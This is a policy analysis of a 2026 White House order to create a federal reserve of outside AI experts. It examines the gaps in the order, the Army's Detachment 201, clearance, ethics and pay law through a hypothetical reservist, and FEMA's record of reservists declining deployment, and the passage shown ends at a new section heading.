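President Trump ordered the AI reserve in a White House memorandum on 5 June 2026. It did not need a vote in Congress, which had enacted none of the bills for a digital corps or a civilian cyber reserve. Section 5(b) gave OPM's director 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of "non-governmental AI talent" to support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed". OPM does not appear to have announced anything about the reserve since.

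### What the order requires

OPM must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of War and Energy, the White House budget director, the president's advisers on science, national security and homeland security, and the relevant intelligence agencies. In federal orders, coordination usually means more than consultation, so Homeland Security would probably have the most influence after OPM. This makes sense because its cyber agency, CISA, already helps victims of attacks.

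OPM could meet the 120-day deadline in section 5(b) merely by setting up a working group, whereas the memorandum's next paragraph gives intelligence and defence officials the same 120 days to "develop and implement" an AI training curriculum. The White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, uses the stronger word "establishing", but the memorandum sets no date by which the reserve must exist.

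OPM doesn't have to report its progress. Two other tasks with 120-day deadlines, on managing AI risk and on testing methods, require officials to submit documents to the White House for review. Section 5(b) has no such requirement, so OPM could have complied in full on 3 October without Congress or the public knowing.

### What the order leaves open

A working reserve needs answers to most of the questions in this table, and the government has published very few.

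| Feature | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Settled | OPM, in coordination with Homeland Security |
| Host once it is running | Unknown | The memorandum names no permanent host |
| Who can join | Settled in outline | AI specialists from outside government |
| Standard of members | Reported | "Top" experts, according to the White House fact sheet |
| Size | Unknown | No number or target |
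| Trigger | Unknown | "As needed", with nobody named to decide |
| Pay and length of service | Unknown | No terms |
| Vetting | Unknown | No rule on clearances |
| Conflict rules | Unknown | No rule on members' employers or shares |
| Money | Unknown | The whole memorandum is subject to appropriations |
| Use by civilian agencies | Unknown | Depends on what counts as a national security issue |

The most serious gap for an emergency is that the memorandum doesn't specify what would trigger use of the reserve beyond "as needed." OPM could therefore design a reserve for crises or one for ordinary projects, such as reviewing an agency's choice of AI model. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, which would have described an emergency reserve's job well, but the term appears nowhere else in the published text. Officials may use it in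 the classified annex that the memorandum also orders, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

Civilian agencies would probably have some access to the reserve, because it is to support "Federal efforts". That is broader than the "national security enterprise", the memorandum's term for the War Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. As with the executive reserve, an agency would have a stronger claim to members after an attack than after a model failed by accident. OPM is not required to consult the health department or the Treasury, so the officials who would deal with a failure in hospitals or banks may have little say in the reserve's design.

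The memorandum also tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting personnel. This vetting is meant to protect the companies' technology, but if officials agreed to share the results, it could also give OPM a head start on checking employees who later joined the reserve. Those employees would still need a clearance for classified work.

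The memorandum could also shrink the pool of potential reservists. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It's unclear whether employees of a company that lost its contracts this way could join the reserve. If they could not, the government might lose access to the people who built a model just when that model failed. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing, so OPM could presumably avoid this problem if it planned ahead.

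Whether any of this happens may depend on funding. The order provided none, and OPM would need at least a small office to recruit members and keep their records current. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that such an office for CISA's proposed reserve would cost about $2 million a year. OPM could perhaps find that much in its existing budget, but background investigations, training and members' pay would cost extra.

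### Up to the deadline and after it

OPM spent the summer on other recruitment. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* that OPM and the War Department launched War Force, a branch of the US Tech Force that would fill hundreds of software engineering posts. Applicants had to be US citizens and apply by 10 July. In its July guidance on hiring plans, OPM told agencies to use Tech Force and its branches, and to aim for at least 33 per cent of outside hires to be early in their careers. MeriTalk's account of that guidance does not mention the reserve.

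The deadline fell on a Saturday and passed without a public announcement. The next day Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with OPM's director, Scott Kupor, among its other leaders. The task force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Its charter also includes recommending ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

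The reserve would fit that request well, since the president has already ordered it. Kupor is well placed to suggest it, but he does not seem to have mentioned it in public. In an interview on 12 October, he talked about outside auditors and about the government doing its own checks of AI companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Reserve members could do those checks as routine work, since they would take the same skills as handling an AI emergency.

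Congress does not appear to have filled the gap. The House's drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would test ways of bringing Tech Force and other technical recruits into the War Department, and would require its purchasing staff to show that they understand AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. None of the sections the advocacy group lists would fund the reserve or set its terms, and it is unclear whether any member of Congress has proposed doing so.

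OPM's silence about the reserve is only moderate evidence that nothing has happened. The order concerns national security, and OPM has no duty to publish its progress, so officials may have drawn up a plan or approached a few people privately. But OPM advertised Tech Force and War Force widely because it needed applicants, and it would also need them for a sizable reserve, so it most likely has not started open recruitment.

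### The case for the reserve, and its critics

Two think tanks had proposed different kinds of reserve before Trump signed the order. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) focused on emergencies. It argued that the government had too few AI security specialists to handle a crisis and no quick way to borrow more, because "days matter; our hiring system typically takes months". Existing ways of bringing in outsiders include temporary loans of staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, short appointments of experts and consultants, and hiring under Schedule A, which avoids the usual competition. The government could in principle use all of these in a crisis, but the institute concluded that they would not bring in enough people fast enough.

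The Institute for Law & AI recommended a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from several sectors, with clearances granted in advance. It also wanted agencies to list the AI security experts they already employ, and to sign contracts beforehand with firms that could send staff in a crisis. The list would be the cheapest of the three and would not need a reserve, but it would also show which skills a reserve should look for.

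The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposed something closer to the NSCAI's corps. Its "Tech Force Reserve" would let government use people with technical skills without interrupting their private-sector careers. The institute, founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, was mainly trying to solve everyday recruitment problems such as slow hiring and low pay. The memorandum's wording would fit either think tank's version.

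After the order, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the administration was "right to focus on technical talent", according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. In a later analysis, the group welcomed the reserve as an admission that government cannot permanently employ everyone it would need in a crisis. But it called the reserve the least durable of the recent measures on AI talent, because it has no appropriations or statute behind it and a new president could drop it. The group wants Congress to write a reserve of cleared experts into the annual defence bill instead.

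The group is right that the order is fragile, but a statute alone wouldn't fix that. The National Defense Executive Reserve has been authorized by statute for decades and still fell into neglect. Waiting for Congress could also take years, as supporters of the digital corps discovered. OPM could start now with a small office and a few dozen vetted members, which would give Congress something to fund.

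*Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* (Siskind, 2026), an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, may be referring to the corps' failure, though it could also mean the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge. It compares the present with 1957, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik pushed the federal government to find, recruit and educate technical talent. The comparison supports scholarships or an academy better than it supports a reserve, since much of the response to Sputnik went into training new scientists.

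Unlike the digital corps, the AI reserve has a presidential order and a host agency that already runs a large technology recruitment programme. But the digital corps bills set the length of service, the pay and the penalty for refusing an appointment, all of which OPM still has to work out. The published doubts mostly concern whether this reserve will last, and few people seem to have argued publicly that an AI reserve is a bad idea.

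### The Army's Detachment 201

The Army has already enrolled senior people from AI companies as part-time officers. In June 2025 it announced Detachment 201, a new Army Reserve unit, and made four technology executives lieutenant colonels (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). Three more joined on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump ordered the AI reserve (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026).

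| Member | Position when commissioned | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | June 2025 |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | June 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | June 2025 |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly chief research officer, OpenAI | June 2025 |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | June 2026 |
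| Sam Pullara | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | June 2026 |
| Serkan Piantino | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research; formerly a vice president at Reddit | June 2026 |

Members keep their civilian jobs. They serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. That is 14 eight-hour days, just over a third of the NSCAI's 38 days. The seven members' combined minimum is 784 hours a year, less than two-fifths of a full-time employee's hours. The first four took a two-week introductory course, partly online. Part-time officers of their rank earn roughly $10,000 a year, about the same as the cap in the 2023 digital corps bill. Sankar pledged to give his pay to an Army charity. Those figures come from the 2025 Military.com report *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves*.

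The Army has described the unit's work only in general terms. The first cohort advised on munitions supply chain data, investment in the Army's own arms factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and countering drones. The Army says this work influenced "key initiatives" but has not published enough for outsiders to judge how much. Members advise for a few hours a month, and nothing suggests that the Army has tried calling them in at short notice.

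### The dispute over members' companies

Critics objected more to the companies involved than to the idea. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, defense analysts and congressional aides, and found strong support for bringing technical talent into uniform. Katherine Kuzminski, a personnel expert at the Center for a New American Security think tank, said the Army would need more such people in a war in the Indo-Pacific, including logistics experts from companies like FedEx. But nearly everyone interviewed raised concerns about how the Army launched the unit, and several officials warned that any later deal with a member's company could look like favouritism.

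Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, and Sankar had sold $367.9 million of its shares in 2024. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. Meta had just agreed with Anduril, a defence technology company, to pursue military contracts. On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate, noting that members had kept their industry jobs, MeriTalk reported. It is unclear whether the inspector general investigated.

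At the launch, an Army spokesman said the service would try to avoid conflicts between the officers and their companies, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Another spokesman, Steve Warren, told reporters that the executives were "not making acquisition decisions". By the time the second cohort joined, the Army described more specific safeguards. Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task they receive, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

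This seems to contradict Military.com's report that the first four would not recuse themselves from business with the department, but the two may be about different things. The Army's rules govern what members do as officers, while the 2025 complaint was at least partly about their other jobs, in which an executive could keep selling to the department while meeting its generals as a colleague. Legal review of tasks does little to prevent this. Because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders have to trust the Army that the rules work. People also move from government to AI companies. Dan Driscoll, who swore in the second cohort as Secretary of the Army, resigned later in 2026 and joined OpenAI as an adviser in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).

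Where the rules do apply, they can rule out useful work. DefenseScoop quoted an explanation that one member could not work on any AI programme in his reserve role, but had been "very helpful on talent management". The Army can accept that restriction because it has plenty of other problems for a capable executive to work on, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI reserve, which has no reason to call its members except for AI work.

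The Army says it has cut the time it takes to commission a skilled civilian as an officer from more than 18 months to about six months, which is still far too slow for an emergency. It also normally commissions fewer than 50 people a year directly from civilian life, most of them doctors, lawyers and chaplains, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*.

The Army now plans to offer more of these commissions to people with three to five years' experience in AI, robotics or networks, who would serve as lieutenants and captains in operational units, and to assess candidates every quarter. These engineers would suit an AI emergency better than chief technology officers because they could test a model themselves. If OPM opened enrolment in January 2027 and took as long as the Army to process each person, the first members of the AI reserve would be ready in about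 July, 13 months after Trump ordered it.

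## From the call to the first day of work: authority, vetting, leave and conflicts of interest

The Army needs about six months to turn a skilled civilian into an officer. Much of that time goes to steps that a reserve could finish long before members are called up. Nina, a hypothetical reserve member, is a US citizen who tests models for dangerous abilities at a frontier developer. She earns $600,000 a year and owns $2 million of her employer's shares. She joined the AI reserve 18 months ago and got a top-secret clearance through it. One Monday, an AI agent that several hundred hospitals use starts altering patients' records. A rival of Nina's employer built the agent's underlying model. The Department of Homeland Security wants people who can find the cause, so it calls her.

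OPM has published no rules for the AI reserve, so Nina's case falls under the general law on people who join the federal government for a short time.

### The power to appoint her

Nina has promised to serve, but an agency still has to appoint her before she becomes an official. The usual open competition takes about 100 days, according to LawAI. Several legal powers let agencies skip it, though each has a gap.

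Under section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code, an agency can take Nina on as an expert or consultant for up to a year or for occasional days. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that experts may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. Diagnosing a frontier model would probably be allowed, because few people at Homeland Security can do it. Sorting through hospitals' logs, which could fill most of her first week, might not be.

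Schedule A, a list of federal jobs exempt from competitive hiring, allows a wider range of duties. One entry lets an agency with a critical need fill a post for 30 days and extend the appointment by another 30. Nina could serve for two months this way before needing a different kind of appointment.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profit organisations and state governments lend staff to an agency and share the cost with it. It excludes for-profit companies, so an agency could use it to borrow a professor but not Nina.

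The institute found that even the faster of these powers routinely take three to six months to use, though on paper an agency could use some of them within days. A reserve could avoid most of that wait by appointing members when they enrol and having them work and draw pay only when called. None of the bills in Congress did this. The 2023 bills for a digital corps and for a cyber reserve at CISA left the appointment until the call, and the U.S. House draft for a new executive reserve left OPM to choose the appointment powers later. The institute also suggested a Schedule A entry specifically for AI security experts in a crisis. This seems like an obvious early step, since OPM could create the entry without Congress and the president has told it to set up the AI reserve.

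Whichever power it used, the agency would probably class Nina as a special government employee. The 130-day limit on such employees applies to the number of days the agency expects her to work at the time it appoints her. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the federal ethics rules, tells agencies to count any day with an hour of real work as a full day. If Nina started on 1 March 2027 and worked every weekday, she would reach 130 days in late August. The agency could keep her on as an ordinary temporary employee, but she would lose the lighter rules on outside pay that make the job affordable.

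### Her clearance

Enrolment saves Nina the most time on her clearance. In January to March 2026, a top-secret clearance took 148 days on average from the first form to the decision, and a secret clearance took 85. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body responsible for reforming federal vetting. The council's targets are 75 days for top-secret clearances and 40 for secret ones.

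These averages understate the wait because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. In the next quarter the council also published figures that included every case, though only for the investigation stage. Top-secret investigations took 82 days on average, compared with 67 for the fastest 90 per cent. An AI researcher with relatives abroad or foreign business ties is more likely than most people to be in the slowest tenth. The Institute for Law & AI says that rules on past drug use could also disqualify or put off many people in Silicon Valley.

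The official data on clearance times have also been unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the timeliness figures it analysed for 2024 were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Much of what the government reported between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards. The 2026 figures should therefore be better, but GAO has not yet audited them.

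Employees of defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reports 243 days for a top-secret clearance and 197 for a secret one. More than half of each wait comes after the investigation, while officials decide. A government planning to rely on firms on retainer would therefore have to start clearing their staff earlier than its own reservists.

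One way agencies can put someone to work sooner is a preliminary determination, which lets the person start while the investigation continues. The decision is based on fingerprints, forms and the most revealing record checks. In April to June 2026 it took 11 days on average for posts in the secret tier and 24 for those in the top-secret tier. About 80 per cent of new staff start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary determination does not by itself give access to classified files.

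The other is an interim clearance, which does give temporary access to classified material. LawAI thinks interim clearances can save months and that agencies underuse them, perhaps because they overestimate the chance of a later refusal. It also notes that the government has cleared some political appointees in days when an agency head or the White House made the case a priority. This is more likely to work for one or two people than for fifty AI experts at once, who would all need priority from the same investigators.

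Nina needs none of this because she already has a clearance, but Homeland Security still has to accept it. Moving a clearance within the War Department takes up to two days, according to the council's supplemental figures. The council has no reliable figure for moves between departments, and Nina would need such a move if OPM or another agency had sponsored her. To see very secret intelligence, she would also need extra approval and a seat in a secure room.

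Keeping her clearance current should be fairly cheap. Since the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, the government no longer reinvestigates cleared people every few years and instead runs automated checks on their records. Two of the council's four leaders are Scott Kupor, who has to set up the AI reserve, and Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force. They could therefore give reservists priority in vetting without having to persuade another agency.

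Early enrolment would not do the same for noncitizens. A foreign colleague of Nina's could work only on the unclassified part of the response.

### Leave from her employer

Current law does not require Nina's employer to release her. The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA), which protects military reservists' jobs, does not cover ordinary temporary work for a civilian agency. If her employer refused, she could resign or stay in her current job.

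USERRA would give reservists considerable job protection. A company must take a returning reservist back into the job she would have held if she had never left, with the seniority and pay that go with it. If she was away for one to six months, it can't fire her without cause for six months after she returns. If she was away longer, that protection lasts a year. She must give notice before she leaves if she can, and after an absence of 31 to 180 days she has 14 days to ask for her job back. Her absences from one employer can generally total up to five years. The company does not have to pay her while she is away.

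Most of the reserve bills copied this law in some form. The CISA bill directed the Labor Department to write protections at least as strong, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The Congressional Budget Office expected the cost to employers to be small, mainly because no more than 30 people could serve at once. That reasoning is sound for a pilot, but it leaves out how unevenly AI expertise is spread. A bank would hardly notice losing one engineer, but ten reservists from one developer's safety team might be most of the people who understand a particular problem.

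OPM cannot give Nina the same right by rule, because only Congress can impose this duty on private employers. Until Congress acts, the best OPM could do is ask each employer to sign an agreement when its employee enrols, as FEMA did for the executive reserve. An agreement would be useful even if a court would never enforce it, because a company that had publicly promised to lend its staff would find it embarrassing to refuse. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies may resist lending people in a crisis because their own need for those people has increased. Nina's employer, for example, may be checking whether its own models have the same fault.

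### Her pay

As an expert, Nina could earn at most about $630 a day in 2026, the daily rate for the top step of the main federal pay scale before any local supplement. Her ordinary salary is about $2,300 per working day, so she would lose roughly $100,000 over 60 working days if her employer stopped paying her. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security pay experts more than the cap when it has an urgent need, but it probably wouldn't match a frontier developer's salaries.

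Nina's employer can solve the problem by continuing to pay her. Section 209 of title 18 makes it a crime for regular officials to take a salary, or a top-up to their salary, from anyone but the government as payment for their government work. It exempts special government employees and people who serve without pay, so Nina could collect her full company salary throughout her 130 days. The exemption would not cover an engineer on a two-year Tech Force posting, which is why that programme expects people from partner companies to take unpaid leave or resign.

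Engineers at these companies often receive stock that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages over several years. The Tech Force expects its recruits to keep such awards, but LawAI notes that companies have to review each case and that ethics officials may have to review it again whenever a recruit's work changes. If Congress extended USERRA to AI reservists, awards that depend only on time with the employer would probably continue to vest while they were away. That would remove a reason to refuse the call, but it would also increase members' stake in their employers while they worked for government.

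### The ethics check

Homeland Security's lawyers have to decide whether Nina may work on this incident. Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter when she knows it will affect her financial interests. The interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation that employs her or has arranged to employ her later count as hers. Special government employees have no general exemption. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the offence was wilful.

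Taking part includes advising, recommending and investigating, so Nina could break the law without making any decisions. Unpaid leave would not help, because she would still have a job to go back to. The section covers only "particular matters", which focus on specific parties or an identifiable class of them. An investigation of one company's model is clearly a particular matter. General advice to hospitals about backing up their records would probably not be covered.

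Nina could not join the investigation without a waiver if her own employer had built the faulty model. A rival built it, so the answer is less obvious. Under the regulations, it depends on whether the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on her employer's finances. If Homeland Security might tell hospitals to stop using the rival's product, her employer could expect to win some of that business. A cautious lawyer would probably call that gain predictable, since only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, but a bolder one would call it speculation.

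The usefulness of a reserve recruited from industry may depend on which lawyer's reading of the conflict-of-interest rules is right. Suppose it has 100 members, 20 from each of five developers. If a member's conflict covers only their own employer, 80 members could work on any one developer's model, but none could if it also covers their employer's rivals. OPM should ask the Office of Government Ethics for a written answer before it recruits anyone. The CISA bill required similar consultation on its own guidance.

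After she left, Nina could never represent her company to the government on the specific investigation she had worked on. If she served more than 60 days in a year, she also could not represent the company on any specific case pending at the department during that year. These restrictions might matter little to an engineer who rarely deals with officials, but they could affect every meeting for a head of safety whose job includes negotiating with the government about model testing.

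In April 2026 Kupor would not rule out conflicts of interest from bringing private-sector workers into government, according to *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### Waivers

Section 208 lets the official who appoints a person waive the ban in advance and in writing. The person must first disclose the interest in full, and the official must then find that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. A few thousand dollars of shares might qualify, but it would be hard to honestly make that finding about a $2 million stake in the company under investigation.

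Small holdings often need no waiver. The ethics rules exempt up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company that is a party to the matter, along with most diversified funds. The exemption for shares doesn't cover private companies, so it wouldn't help an engineer whose employer had not yet gone public.

A looser test applies to special government employees who sit on formal federal advisory committees. The official only has to find that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A government that wanted Nina's opinion in an emergency could therefore set up an AI emergency committee beforehand and appoint her to it. The government would have to draw up a charter, balance the membership and normally announce meetings, and the committee could only advise. But an existing committee could probably answer an urgent question, such as whether a developer's explanation is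 plausible, faster than lawyers could write twenty ordinary waivers.

A waiver protects Nina from prosecution but does not make her more credible. If she finds that the rival's model is unsafe and hospitals switch to her employer's, the rival and its lawyers will cite her shares as a reason to doubt the finding.

### The other remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy is recusal, where the member stands aside from matters that affect her interests. It is free and immediate, but an AI reserve, unlike the Army, has little other work to give a recused member. Recusal would leave Nina to help hospitals restore their records. That work is necessary, but many people outside frontier developers could do it just as well.

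Selling the shares, known as divestment, would resolve only part of Nina's conflict, because her employer's interests would still count as hers. It would also be expensive. Officials who have to sell can normally get a certificate that lets them put off the capital gains tax, but the tax code excludes special government employees. If nearly all of Nina's $2 million were profit, the federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent would be about $476,000. She could not sell awards she did not yet fully own, and a private company may restrict sales of the rest. The Institute for Law & AI thinks short appointments make divestment unappealing, which seems too mild. The America First Policy Institute's brief lists divestment rules among the things that make government uncompetitive with industry.

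If Nina sold after the call, she would be trading with knowledge of a serious failure that the public might not know about, and she could face an insider trading inquiry. Any sale would therefore have to happen at enrolment, and few people would pay a tax bill of that size for an emergency that might never come.

Government could instead recruit people who don't work for frontier AI developers. Academics can come on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and are freer to publish unwelcome findings. But some consult for developers or hold their shares, and a university's dependence on a developer's grant could also create a conflict under section 208. The main drawback is that professors rarely see how a company trains its newest models or what its internal tests found, which are probably the first things an investigator would want to understand.

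Former employees of frontier developers are a better source than they may appear. Once they have sold their shares and have no arrangement to return, section 208 mostly stops applying. Under a separate impartiality rule, officials should avoid matters involving a company they left within the past year. Breaking that rule is not a crime, and the agency can set it aside if the government's need for the person outweighs the concern about impartiality. Those who have also worked in government may be easier to clear because, according to GAO, the newer vetting rules do not require people who left government less than five years ago to repeat initial vetting.

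Former employees' knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left a developer two years ago knows how its engineers think and where they keep their records, but may never have worked with anything like the model that failed. Confidentiality agreements could also make former employees cautious. Federal trade secrets law protects people who tell an official about a secret in confidence to help investigate a suspected breach of the law, but it may not cover disclosures about an accident in which no breach is suspected. Government would do well to agree with developers in advance on what former employees can disclose.

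The remaining remedy is to pair Nina with a permanent official who has no stake in any developer. She would do the technical analysis, and the official would check it and make the decision. Section 208 also covers advice, so pairing alone would not make her work lawful. It would strengthen the case for a waiver, because under the ethics rules, officials are supposed to consider how much discretion the person will have. Pairing would take up the permanent official's time in the weeks when it is scarcest, and the official would have to understand the analysis well enough to notice if it is slanted. The Institute for Law & AI describes the government's own AI teams as small and overextended, so pairing might work for ten reservists but not for a hundred.

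A developer's engineers can help the government without joining it. The company that built the faulty model can send them as its representatives to explain how the model works and run tests that officials request. They would need no appointment, no waiver and, for unclassified work, no clearance. But they would be speaking for the company, so the government would need independent people to question them. This suggests that former staff and academics should form the core of the reserve for investigating companies. Serving engineers like Nina would work mainly on incidents in which no developer's interests were at stake, such as an attack on a hospital by criminals using a freely available model. They would join an investigation of a company only when nobody else had the skill, and then with a waiver and a partner.

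### Equipment and access

Nina also needs an identity card, an agency-approved laptop, and accounts on the right systems. Agencies issue the card after checking identity documents and fingerprints in person. These routine steps can easily take longer than the legal work, but they are also the easiest to do in advance. The reserve could issue the equipment at enrolment and have members log in every month, so that accounts do not expire and software stays up to date.

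Access to the model is harder to arrange. Testing a frontier model requires specialised computers and probably the developer's own tools, so a government laptop would be of little use. The rival would be very unlikely to send the department its model's weights, and officials would be unwise to want a copy, since someone might steal it. Nina would more likely work in the rival's offices or through a restricted connection that the rival controlled.

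The rival might object to Nina in particular, because in a few months she would return to building a competing product. Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including special government employees, to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but she would still remember what she had seen. The rival would accept an independent tester much more easily. If the government and the developers had not agreed beforehand on who may see what, Nina could spend her first week waiting for lawyers.

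### Two timelines

Nina's first days might go this way if the lawyers decided that she had no conflict of interest, or only one that her agency had already dealt with.

| Step | Day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security calls Nina | 0 | Start of the count |
| She accepts, and her employer confirms that she can go | 1 | Assumption: the employer agreed to the terms at enrolment |
| Ethics lawyers check her financial disclosure against the companies involved | 2 | Assumption: the disclosure is on file and up to date |
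| Homeland Security accepts her clearance | 3 | Up to two days within the War Department, according to the Performance Accountability Council; the same speed elsewhere is an assumption |
| She travels, collects her equipment and logs in | 4 | Assumption: her accounts already exist |
| Permanent staff brief her, and she starts useful work | 5 | Assumption |

The table assumes that she already has an appointment and only has to begin work, so five days is a good result but not an exceptional one. The Marine cyber reservists deployed in March 2026 received their orders within 36 hours, though they belonged to an organisation that routinely mobilises people.

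Suppose Homeland Security also wants Paul, an equally good engineer who never enrolled. He is a US citizen with no conflict of interest, his employer is happy to release him, and the agency treats his case as urgent. The days below count from the same Monday.

| Step | Secret post | Top-secret post | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency finds Paul, selects him and asks for his vetting forms | 10 | 10 | Assumption |
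| A preliminary determination lets him start | 21 | 34 | Averages of 11 and 24 days, from the Performance Accountability Council |
| He has an appointment, equipment and a briefing, and starts unclassified work | 25 | 38 | Assumption: four more days |
| He receives his full clearance | 95 | 158 | Averages of 85 and 148 days for the fastest 90 per cent, from the Performance Accountability Council |
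| He starts classified work | 99 | 162 | Assumption: four days for accounts and a briefing |

Enrolment would let people start unclassified work about three weeks sooner in a secret post and nearly five weeks sooner in a top-secret one. They could start top-secret work more than five months sooner. An interim clearance could remove much of that last difference, but there seems to be no current official average for how long one takes.

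Paul's timeline is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the agency's personnel office, ethics lawyers and technicians all finish while he waits for vetting. The Institute for Law & AI considers three to six months normal for the faster hiring routes. At that pace, he would start even unclassified work between about day 90 and day 180. FedScoop found a long lag between hiring recruits and getting them to work even at the Tech Force, which had the White House's backing.

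Nina's timeline could also slip, for different reasons. If she had changed employers since enrolling, the new company would not have agreed to anything, and the lawyers would need a new disclosure. If her accounts had expired, she might wait another week for them (again an assumption). If OPM had enrolled her but never finished her clearance, she could start classified work at most ten days before Paul.

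## How many members turn up: evidence from disaster and military reserves

Nina's and Paul's timelines both depend on the person called saying yes. The best evidence on how often people accept comes from FEMA, which calls up thousands of part-time staff after large disasters and records who declines.

### FEMA's reservists

FEMA hires its reservists for two years at a time and pays them only while they are deployed. They must be ready to deploy at 24 hours' notice unless they have approved leave. A reservist who doesn't answer an order within 24 hours counts as having declined, and FEMA can dismiss anyone who declines three orders in a year without good reason. The executive reserve's obligation was weaker, because members faced no penalty for not turning up.

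At the end of fiscal year 2017 FEMA had 6,793 reservists, 15 per cent short of its target, according to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020). At the peak of that year's season, when hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires followed one another within weeks, FEMA had 14,684 people deployed. About 32 per cent of them, or roughly 4,700, were reservists, which is 69 per cent of everyone on the reservist rolls. FEMA reached this high share through weeks of repeated requests, so a single call would probably bring in fewer.

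GAO also calculated the share of people who declined, counting only those whom FEMA's deployment system listed as available.

| Disaster | Share who declined |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | 30% |
| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | 43% |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 48% |
| California wildfires, October 2017 | 42% |
| California wildfires, December 2017 | 18% |
| Hurricane Florence, 2018 | 38% |
| Hurricane Michael, 2018 | 42% |
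| California wildfires, November 2018 | 40% |

The simple average of the decline rates is 38 per cent, so about 62 per cent accepted. The rates cover all of FEMA's disaster staff, including permanent employees who may decline because of their everyday duties, so the rate for reservists alone could differ somewhat.

FEMA officials blamed the high refusal rate for Maria on harsh conditions in Puerto Rico and on fatigue after Harvey and Irma. Neither would deter many AI experts from a first call to an office in Washington, though fatigue could matter by the second or third. But AI experts would fully share another reason to refuse. Reservists' civilian jobs had no legal protection, so leaving for a disaster could cost them their main income. Congress protected FEMA reservists' jobs with a 2022 law, according to Government Executive (2023). GAO's later figures are mostly for availability, so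 it is hard to tell whether refusals then fell. An AI reservist today has no more protection than FEMA's reservists had in 2017.

A shortage of available staff limited FEMA at least as much as refusals did. When Maria struck, 18 of FEMA's 23 cadres (groups of staff who do the same kind of work) had a quarter or less of their people available, partly because many were still working on Harvey and Irma. If a cadre had 25 per cent available and 48 per cent of those declined, only 13 per cent of its members could have gone to Puerto Rico. Any reserve could face a similar shortage if a second emergency came soon after the first.

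FEMA's request system also slows deployment, because it picks people in rotation and moves to the next on the list when someone declines. At the refusal rate for Hurricane Maria, about one post in nine would still be empty after three requests, which could take three days if each person used the full 24 hours to reply. Rotation is fair to staff who expect to deploy every year, but a small AI reserve should call everyone with the right skill at once and send home anyone it doesn't need.

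Stricter terms can also shrink a reserve. In 2012 FEMA required reservists to deploy for more days and reassigned many to less senior positions. Officials told GAO that many experienced reservists then left. Congress could pass a law giving AI reservists a strict duty to report, but people with well-paid jobs elsewhere would find it even easier to leave than FEMA's reservists did.

### Whether those who came could do the work

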